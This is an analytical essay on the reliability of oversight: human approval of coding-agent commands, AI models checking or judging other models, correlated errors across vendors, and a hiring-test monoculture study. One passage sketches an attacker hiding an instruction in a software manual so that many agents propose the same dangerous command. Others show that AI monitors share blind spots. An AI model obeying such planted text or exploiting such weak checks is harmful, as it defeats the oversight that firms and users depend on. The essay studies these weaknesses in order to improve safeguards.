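Some tasks still suit people and AI working together. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant helped people check whether court cases met the requirements for a judgment against a defendant. It raised accuracy by 6% and cut review time by more than 25% compared with people working alone. The study therefore shows that AI can help reviewers, but it provides little evidence of how much reviewers help AI.

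### How often people approve what agents ask

An agent can ask for approval hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This figure alone is weak evidence that users review carelessly, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

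A test with a planted dangerous command is much more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An effect this large is hard to dismiss, even though the testers were not working on their own code and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these approvals with an automated check.

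Many users had already stopped reviewing commands, and started the program with permission checks bypassed in 25% of interactive sessions. A company's policy may require a developer to approve each command while its developers have switched the approval requests off, which is decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default on most of its plans, though not yet for large enterprise customers. Firms on those plans that had never changed the setting moved from one method of oversight to another on a date their vendor chose.

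### The same weakness, with and without a common trigger

The experiments are evidence that many firms share a poor control, but not that those firms will fail together.

Suppose forty companies use a programming agent, and their developers miss 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. The agent proposes one such command a year at each company, in a random week. About 35 of the companies will have an accident during the year, an average of less than one a week. The chance that ten or more will have an accident in any given week is about one in a billion.

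Now suppose an attacker hides an instruction in the online manual of a popular piece of software. All forty agents read the manual on the same day and propose the same dangerous command. The developers are as careless as before, and each company again faces one dangerous command that year. About 35 companies still have an accident, but they all have it that day.

In this example, the number of companies that have accidents depends on the quality of review, while the trigger affects only the timing. A control that caught 89% of dangerous commands, as the automated check did in Anthropic's test, would leave four or five accidents with or without a common trigger. Better review is therefore worth having even if no one expects a common trigger.

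AI advice may also make reviewers' mistakes more alike. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who labelled text without help made fairly random errors, while those who corrected a machine's suggestions made more systematic ones. Forty loan officers who read accounts unaided will overlook different things, but if they all check summaries from the same model, they could easily miss the same guarantee. This is still a prediction, because none of these experiments followed several firms over time or recorded when their reviewers failed.

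### What a weak reviewer is still good for

Defenders of human review can accept most of this evidence and still want to keep the rule. Reviewers catch gross errors quite well (82% for simple slips). They also take some decisions seriously. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task instead of a single command, users reject 39% of the plans. Even the careless developers in the example prevent about five accidents a year, which would also happen if a company dropped their reviews without replacing them.

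Review also makes someone responsible. A borrower who is refused a loan can ask a named person to look again, and that person can reverse the decision. This helps even if the reviewer rarely notices errors unprompted, because customers often notice them.

However, making someone responsible for a decision doesn't enable them to prevent mistakes. If a nurse has ten seconds for each letter, blaming her for an omission will do little to protect the next patient, and may make things worse by letting the hospital treat the matter as closed. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that adding layers of formal oversight can reduce an organisation's real control by dividing authority among too many people. The paper offers no data, but the idea fits with Green's worry about who gets the blame.

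I would keep the reviewer in most cases but stop counting the review as a safeguard against subtle errors until someone has measured it.

### Repairing the review

The simplest way to measure how well people review is to plant errors in their normal work and count how many they catch. Ten can be enough, because a reviewer who catches 80% of errors has less than a 0.1% chance of finding three or fewer of them, while one as inattentive as Anthropic's testers has about a 96% chance of doing that badly. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, since they know the next item could be a test. The firm has to remove each planted error before it reaches a patient or customer.

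Limits on workload should help, but probably not enough. Anthropic's testers got worse as the requests piled up, yet even early in a session they caught only about one dangerous command in six. Under time pressure, the pathologists didn't give in to wrong advice more often, but they made bigger errors. Asking people fewer and more important questions may work better. For example, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses the automated check for all his own code, but reviews the agent's comments himself when they go to other teams.

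Warnings can also direct attention to doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had deliberately put errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be anything from trivial to large. The ratings came from three other AI models, so an error that all three missed could get a green light.

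Article 14 requires a second reviewer for biometric matches, but adding one would help most with errors that are already easy to catch. Two people working independently, with the error rates in Beck and colleagues' experiment, would both miss about 3% of simple slips but 48% of the errors that broke a rule. The 48% would be higher if the same suggestion misled them both.

Green would go further and require an agency to justify using an algorithm, present evidence that its form of human oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm. Testing reviewers with planted errors could supply some of that evidence, but firms that bought the same set of test cases would all fail to test for the errors it omits.

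## Using one AI model to check another

A firm can use a second language model, instead of a person, to review an AI's output. The second model can grade each output, block those it classifies as wrong, or pass doubtful ones to a person. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes this as a typical guardrail in systems already in use, and the credit-risk tool that an OpenAI engineer designed for BBVA included agents that evaluated other agents' output. The check costs little and isn't subject to fatigue, and firms can copy it about as easily as the rule that a person must review everything.

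A firm might buy the two models from different vendors to avoid shared blind spots. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and researchers have measured this many times.

### How much a second model helps

Suppose fraudsters send a bank 1,000 forged payslips. One model accepts 10% of them as genuine and a second model accepts 5%. The bank accepts a payslip only if both models do.

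If the models' errors are independent, the second model accepts 5% of the 100 forgeries that fooled the first, so five get through. But if every forgery that fools the second model also fools the first, 50 get through, even though each model is as accurate as before. The bank would then do just as well with the second model alone.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that also covers the cases in between. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. Then

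Share of false claims that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

With a correlation of 0.1, about 12 forged payslips get through. With a correlation of 0.3, about 25 do, five times as many as with independent errors. The correlation can't exceed 0.69 in this example, and at that level all 50 get through.

### The study of 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied how often models make the same mistake. The researchers took answers from two public leaderboards that rank models by their scores on standard tests. The leaderboard from HuggingFace, a platform for sharing AI models, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Stanford's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. For a third dataset, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter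 of the 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison.

On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. The models' errors in rating CVs were also strongly correlated.

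Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also give the same wrong answer to more than a third of the questions they both missed. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree "too much" can change drastically with the baseline, models and questions that researchers choose. But shared errors are a problem for a firm that uses one model to check another, whether they come from a flaw in both models or from questions that would mislead anyone.

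A checker would miss fewer than 60% of errors, since it often gets the question right. If two models each get 20% of questions wrong and their errors overlap only by chance, both are wrong on 4% of questions. They give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, or 2.4% of all questions, so comparing their answers would miss about one in eight of the first model's errors. In practice, the models also tend to fail on the same questions, so the comparison catches fewer errors than this.

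Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture (the underlying model design) added about 8 points on HuggingFace, the only dataset with that information. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more, compared with about 2 points for a shared company. On HuggingFace, the effects of accuracy and a shared company were similar in size.

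A buyer who picks the best model from each of two vendors could therefore get more overlap than expected. Vendors' names can also be misleading. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Newer studies found heavy overlap in models' errors on other tasks. When language models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and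 Gemini on 568 questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, although that range comes from earlier research with different questions.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

An AI model that judges another model's answers will mark a false answer as correct if it makes the same error. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were for this reason, especially models from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong when they would have answered incorrectly.

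Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that err like them. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't count two models as alike just because both are usually right. Their measure, called CAPA, is

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions should agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and identical, fully confident models score 1. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that give slightly more probability to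 different answers don't count as complete opposites.

Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions from many subjects, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Part of this was deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

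A firm that uses an AI judge to choose between vendors may pick the model whose mistakes the judge is least able to detect. If it then uses the same judge to monitor that model, the monitoring reports will look good for the same reason.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much as *k* correlated ones is roughly

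*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

where *ρ* is now the average correlation between judges. The denominator is the factor by which correlation increased the variance of failures across firms. For these nine judges the formula gives 2.2, and with the same average correlation no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But the nine judges were also worth only about two in a separate test where they chose the better of two AI answers.

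The judges in that study include older models such as GPT-4o. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes a small test with seven newer graders from several companies, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The researchers planted one error at a time in copies of a data science project. Only invented data substantially affected the average mark. A copy whose headline stated the wrong result still got 92% on average, and two graders gave it 100%. A grader may have noticed an error and decided it deserved only a small deduction, so the marks don't prove that the models missed it. But a firm that released every project with a mark above 80% would have released the copy with the wrong headline, whichever of the seven graders it used.

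### Are models' mistakes becoming more alike?

Commercial AI services already shared many errors before companies built most of their products on language models. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) analysed a three-year audit of services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The audit covered three competing services for each of three tasks, which were recognising spoken commands, classifying emotions in faces and judging whether a text was positive. On one speech dataset, the three speech services had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the about 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent.

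Improvements rarely helped with cases that all three services got wrong. When a service improved from one year to the next, on average only 10% of the errors it fixed were cases where both rivals had also failed, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service for judging texts reduced its error rate on one dataset by 2.5 percentage points. It fixed 78 cases that all three services had got wrong, but it also made new mistakes on 78 cases that its rivals were already getting wrong, so the number of cases where all three failed didn't change.

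Two checkers can make the same mistake because the case is hard. Toups and colleagues also compared how two AI models and two dermatologists judged 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did. On photographs that both dermatologists got right, the two models failed together no more often than chance would predict. Replacing an AI checker with a person therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors either.

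The best evidence that language models' mistakes are becoming more similar comes from comparing weaker models with stronger ones. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. This fits what Kim and colleagues found, but both studies date from the first half of 2025. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 models and found that newer releases from six major providers answered somewhat more alike. The trend became weak and statistically insignificant when the researchers compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships. The study also measured matching answers, which are not necessarily mistakes.

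In a study of 67 models from 21 providers, the corrected results show that none of the 330 questions in a mathematics test defeated every model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) originally reported that all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the questions, more than twice the share that a standard statistical model of their correlations predicted. The study's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), withdrew this result in September after an audit traced all 17 of these shared failures to evaluation errors. Sixteen were grading errors, for instance because the answer key contained "864 inches²" in a form that no response could match, and the other involved an answer that had been cut off.

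That correction is good news, but it doesn't measure how well one model checks another. Among 67 models, at least one is very likely to get a question right, but most firms use only one or two checkers. The original study also proved that the average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Pairs can share many errors even if there is no question that every model gets wrong.

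The mistake also casts some doubt on the rising trend. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 1% of a test's questions. This hardly matters for models that get 20% of questions wrong. But if two excellent models each seem to get 2% wrong, half of those errors are faults in the test that both models share. Their mistakes will look more alike because they have few real mistakes left. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded answers to separate models' errors from those of graders and tests. Studies of shared error should do this as standard practice.

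Faulty tests can't explain all of the overlap. Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.28 on a carefully curated set of simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". More capable models probably shared more of their errors up to early 2025, but it is unclear whether the overlap has kept growing since.

Even if models' errors have become more correlated, a more accurate pair of models can still let fewer errors through. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Then 8.8% of false claims get past both. If each model's error rate falls to 5% while the correlation rises to 0.5, only 2.6% get past both. However, the second model, acting as the checker, now misses 53% of the first model's errors, up from 44%.

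### What makes a check more independent

Using a checker from a different model family does little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of these shared errors, and the rest depends on the models' accuracy. The share of false claims accepted by both models ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a firm would learn much more by testing the pair it plans to use than by looking at the brands.

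In Kohli's study, neither rewording the instructions nor changing the order of the possible answers affected the correlation between the judges' errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. All nine judges had the same task and the same sentences, so these results don't rule out gains from telling checkers to look for different things.

A firm can also choose models by how differently they write, which doesn't require an answer key. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models answer open-ended questions and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Answers that compress well together share a lot of structure. Models that differed more on this measure were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Groups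 of five models chosen for their differences had a modest advantage, giving about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

Giving the checker different evidence seems more promising, though few studies have measured the benefit. If both models read the same faulty customer record, even a very accurate checker may approve the error. *PACE* (2026) explains that a model that can't answer from its evidence can improve only by receiving new information, but it also cites a benchmark in which AI agents received such information and failed to use it. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) varies the checking model and the source of its data separately. It cites a proof that a system that receives only the checkers' reports can't distinguish independent confirmation from several reports with the same origin.

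Specialised checkers may also help. *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* (2025) reports correlations of only 0.05 to 0.25 between programs that inspected code for different kinds of problems. This is weak evidence, because the main test covered 99 code samples. The combined system also flagged 72% of another 300 samples for correction, which could mean many false alarms.

Asking the opposite question can reveal some shared errors with little effort. If two models both answer yes to "Is 61 smaller than 72?" and to "Is 61 larger than 72?", both have made a mistake, and a checker can see that without knowing the right answer. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of models' direct answers, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't expose a consistent error, such as when both models answer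 that 61 is larger and not smaller.

### New vendor, same gap

The hypothetical consultancy that sold forty hospitals a template for discharge letters might add an AI checker to the template, with instructions to flag every statement that the patient's record doesn't support. The checker would catch an invented allergy but, like the template's human checks, would miss an omitted blood thinner. A hospital that switches to a better model from another vendor but keeps the same instructions will probably catch more invented allergies and still miss the blood thinner.

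A hospital could close this gap without a second vendor by having a simple program compare the medicines in the letter with those in the patient's record. Gradient Institute recommends combining different methods in this way, including human review, fixed rules and AI judges with different training. But if the record is wrong, the program and both models can all miss the error. A call to the patient's pharmacy would then be more useful than a third model.

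The measurements support the claim that an oversight gap can remain after a firm changes vendors. They are weaker evidence that firms will fail in the same week, because they compare answers to test questions, and none of the studies tracked AI checkers at several firms over time. A common trigger, such as a change to the national drug list, could still expose the gap at all forty hospitals. To find such a gap beforehand, a supervisor would have to compare the checkers' instructions and data sources as well as their vendors.

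## One vendor's hiring tests at 156 employers

Records from pymetrics, a company that sold hiring tests, let researchers follow the same people across many firms that used related models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, about half of which had annual revenues above $5 billion. pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

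### How the games become a recommendation

An applicant plays 12 or 16 short online games that are supposed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5.

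The average position received 2,404 applications, and pymetrics recommended 58% of applicants per position. Bommasani and colleagues count the rest as rejected, because recruiters can hardly read thousands of applications by hand. The researchers didn't see whom the employers interviewed or hired.

Of the 555 models, 42 served more than one company. Anyone who applied to two companies that shared a model could get an identical score from both, but very few people did. Much more often, different models scored a person's results from the same games. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days, so someone who played badly because of a fever would have those results used in every pymetrics application during that time.

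### Rejected everywhere

Some applicants will be rejected from every position they apply for by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers assumed that each position had its actual rejection rate but that decisions were independent across positions. Someone who applies for three positions with rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 60% would then have a 12% chance of being rejected from all three (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). Averaging these probabilities over all applicants gives a baseline to compare with the actual share of applicants rejected everywhere.

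Some of the same researchers had proposed this kind of comparison in *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022). The paper divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In its experiments, training several models on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building them on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on the method of adaptation. Shared rejections therefore have to be measured, because a shared supplier doesn't guarantee them.

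In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten were rejected from all ten. As a rough guide, if every position rejected half its applicants and the decisions were independent, those rates would be 6% and 0.1%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people, but chance could hardly explain a difference this large. The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications the researchers examined.

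Even a weak link between decisions can have this effect. In a simple model where each person has their own fixed chance of rejection, a correlation of about 0.1 between any two decisions raises the figure for four applications from 6% to 10%.

However, the study counts positions, not firms. The 1,746 positions shared only 555 models, so some people with ten rejections may have applied for several jobs at one employer and been screened repeatedly by the same model. Those rejections wouldn't be evidence of correlation across firms.

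A simulation partly avoids this problem because it counts different models. The researchers asked pymetrics to score 1,000 random applicants with 495 models and got results for 939 of them. Even the least successful person got recommendations from 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers looked at models that a person might plausibly encounter because those models had also assessed other applicants to the same jobs. People needed to apply to 25 of these models to get their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the models had been independent, 10 would have been enough. Since 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person, the figure of 25 probably depends on a few people who were unusually hard to place.

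### The experiment with 108 firms

To test whether ordinary employers would have rejected the same people just as often, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a field experiment in which Patrick Kline and two other economists had sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms. They treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one person. Of the fictional people with four applications, 29% heard back from no one, compared with the 33% expected if firms had decided independently. However many applications a person had, the results were statistically indistinguishable from independent decisions.

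Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess rejections at pymetrics may therefore be a distinctive feature of centralised screening. I think this comparison is weaker than it looks. The economists deliberately made their applications about equally appealing, so the fictional applicants, unlike real ones, hardly differed in skill. If a person is a poor fit for most of the jobs they apply for, independent interviewers will also tend to reject them. The experiment shows that 108 firms agreed little about names, ages and club memberships, but not how much they would agree about real people.

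The pymetrics study has no measure of applicants' ability, so it can't separate mistaken rejections from sensible ones. The reused game results very likely explain some of the excess, and differences in ability probably explain some too.

In an interview by Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the first stage and see how they fare. If applicants the model would have rejected do as well as the others, the model is screening out good candidates. If several clients did this and compared results, they could also learn whether they were all missing the same candidates.

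### How a pooled audit missed racial disparities

American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to decide when a hiring process deserves scrutiny. A process has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Researchers at pymetrics had applied this test to all positions together and found no adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from their much larger dataset. pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

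But employers fill one position at a time, and the American guidelines assess discrimination job by job. When the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6%, after correcting for the false alarms that come from running hundreds of tests. Without that correction, the share is 17.6%. The 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Adverse impact against Asian applicants appeared in 5.3% of positions, which received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants.

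Averaging across jobs can hide this. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a job in finance. The warehouse model recommends 70% of the Black applicants and 50% of the white ones. The finance model recommends 30% of the Black applicants and 50% of the white ones. Each group's selection rate across both jobs is 50%, even though a Black applicant for the finance job is only 60% as likely to be recommended as a white one. Bana described roughly this pattern in the pymetrics data.

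Adverse impact can start an investigation but doesn't prove illegal discrimination, and some of the positions may fall outside American law because only about a third of the applicants who gave a country were in the United States. The researchers don't know what caused the disparities. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. The models also learn from each client's current employees, who may not be very diverse.

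Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, and outside researchers it paid had confirmed this for seven models. Bana said she had expected the vendor to be an example of best practice, and that buyers tend to take an audit's findings at face value. Clients can therefore inherit a gap in a vendor's oversight. The clients had different models for different jobs, but a client that relied on the pooled figures couldn't see a disparity in its own models.

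Pooling has a legitimate purpose, because many positions have too few applicants for a reliable test. Suppose 30 Black and 200 white people apply for a job, and the model recommends 44% and 58% of them. The ratio is 0.76, which is below four fifths, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Small employers can't solve this alone, just as a rural hospital can't measure a sepsis model's accuracy on 35 patients. A vendor could report results separately for positions with enough applicants and group similar positions for the rest. The groups would have to be narrow, because when Bommasani and colleagues grouped positions by broad occupation, nearly all the disparities disappeared from the averages.

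### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, much as in the four-fifths rule.

The law could have made employers check for disparities by position, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish between pooled and position-level results. Its worked example appears to merge data from several employers. An employer could therefore switch to a different vendor, follow the city's example and still miss the same kind of disparity. The rules also leave open whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring decision, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).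 Auditors who are unsure have reason to copy the official example.

So far, many employers seem to have done no audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The rest didn't necessarily break the law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Outsiders can't easily tell an exempt employer from one that ignores its duties.

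According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies when an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule people. An employer whose recruiters officially weigh the score alongside other factors could therefore conclude that it has no duty to audit the tool, even if the recruiters nearly always follow the score.

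Enforcement has also been weak. The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, some with the quality and independence of the bias audits. When the state's auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

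The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints better, consult technical experts and review bias audits more thoroughly. But it declined to search for violations beyond those that people complain about, even though applicants who never learn that an algorithm screened them out are unlikely to complain. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources.

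Employers that post a poor audit because nobody will check it are a clear example of decoupling. But stricter enforcement alone wouldn't close the gap at pymetrics, because a company could fully comply with the law by posting a pooled audit. The city would also have to require results by position. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) does at least order a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

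### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

The pymetrics study examines how shared algorithms affect applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines whether they also hurt employers. In its model, firms rank the same candidates and take turns in random order hiring the best person still available. Each firm can use its own interviewers or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking.

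In a simplified example, two firms each hire one of three candidates. Ada would be worth 100 to either firm, Ben 10 and Cal 0. A good ranking puts them in that order, while a bad one moves Ada to last place. Each firm's interviewers produce a good ranking 80% of the time, independently of the other firm's. The algorithm produces one 90% of the time.

If both firms rely on interviews, they miss Ada only when both sets of interviewers overlook her, which happens 4% of the time. One of the firms always hires Ben. The two hires are worth 106 on average. If both firms use the algorithm, a single error makes them both miss Ada. This happens 10% of the time, and the average falls to 100.

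The firms could still both choose the algorithm. The table gives the average value of one firm's hire.

| | Rival uses interviews | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses interviews | 53 | 49.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 58.5 | 50 |

Each firm gets a better hire on average if it uses the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore switch and end up with 50 each instead of 53. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen for any level of human accuracy, provided the errors in the rankings meet certain conditions. The loss can occur without an unusual event such as a faulty update, so firms may not notice that anything is wrong.

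The effect of sharing an algorithm depends heavily on the conditions. Suppose a bad ranking instead puts Cal first, followed by Ada and Ben. If both firms use interviews, each has a separate chance of wrongly ranking Cal first, and their hires are worth 106.4 on average. If they share the algorithm, only one of them can hire Cal, and the average is 109. Sharing helps in this version even if the algorithm is no more accurate than the interviewers. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

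The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, the average hire was worth 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, the loss was about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much total value such a hiring market can lose when firms act in their own interest, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. I would treat Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem as a reason to check whether a better algorithm improves decisions across a whole field, not as evidence that it usually makes them worse.

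### Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture

Manish Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), with the philosopher Brian Hedden. They accept that shared algorithms can do harm but argue that the usual objections are weaker than they seem.

The paper first addresses the fear that a shared algorithm will shut people out of work. If 90 firms each have one job to fill and 100 people want one, ten people will go without whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though different algorithms may change which ten. With a shared algorithm, the runner-up at the first firm can still be the first choice at the second, because the winner is no longer available.

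A shared algorithm also doesn't necessarily make a whole racial or other group more likely to miss out on jobs. If every available algorithm ranked some group last, using only one would guarantee that the group it ranked last got no jobs when there were too few to go round. But under varied algorithms, people can miss out without coming last in any ranking, for example if they come second everywhere and lose to a different person each time. Hedden and Raghavan find plausible assumptions under which variety is better, worse or equally good for such groups. They add that a single algorithm could make discrimination easier to detect. The pymetrics study supports this, because one vendor's records let researchers compare 1,746 positions in the same way.

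Hedden and Raghavan's other main argument is that a shared algorithm can have the benefits of variety. In the example with Ada, suppose the firms combined both sets of interviews with the algorithm and put Ada first if any of the three did. If the three made independent errors, they would all overlook her only 0.4% of the time. Both firms could share the combined ranking, and their hires would be worth 109.6 on average, more than with separate interviews. Hedden and Raghavan also simulated markets with 1,000 candidates and found the same order. A combined algorithm did best, varied algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse.

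They admit that combining everything may not be practical. If the variety comes from hundreds of hiring managers, someone would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Variety also helps less when the judges make the same mistakes, as people and language models often do.

They think the strongest objection to monoculture concerns learning. Suppose the better of two options does badly in its first few trials. If everyone shares the same information, they may all abandon that option and never learn that it was better. Separate groups are less likely to all make this mistake. In the simulations, varied algorithms identified the best option more often than a single ordinary algorithm did. But a little deliberate experimentation can also fix this problem, and many large online platforms already experiment.

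### Which objections apply outside hiring

The fixed number of jobs is a good reason to doubt that shared screening raises overall unemployment, but a weaker reason to doubt that it harms the people it rejects. pymetrics recommends everyone who scores above 0.5 rather than a set number of applicants, so a rejected person doesn't move up when someone else finds a job. Correlation concentrates the rejections on fewer people. Ten rejections for one person probably do more harm than one each for ten people, because long unemployment can damage health, savings and later job prospects.

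Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would respond when people improve, and they regard a system that simply forwards old scores as a caricature. But pymetrics comes fairly close to such a system, because it reuses game results for eleven months. Letting applicants retake the games sooner would give them a new chance without making employers change vendors.

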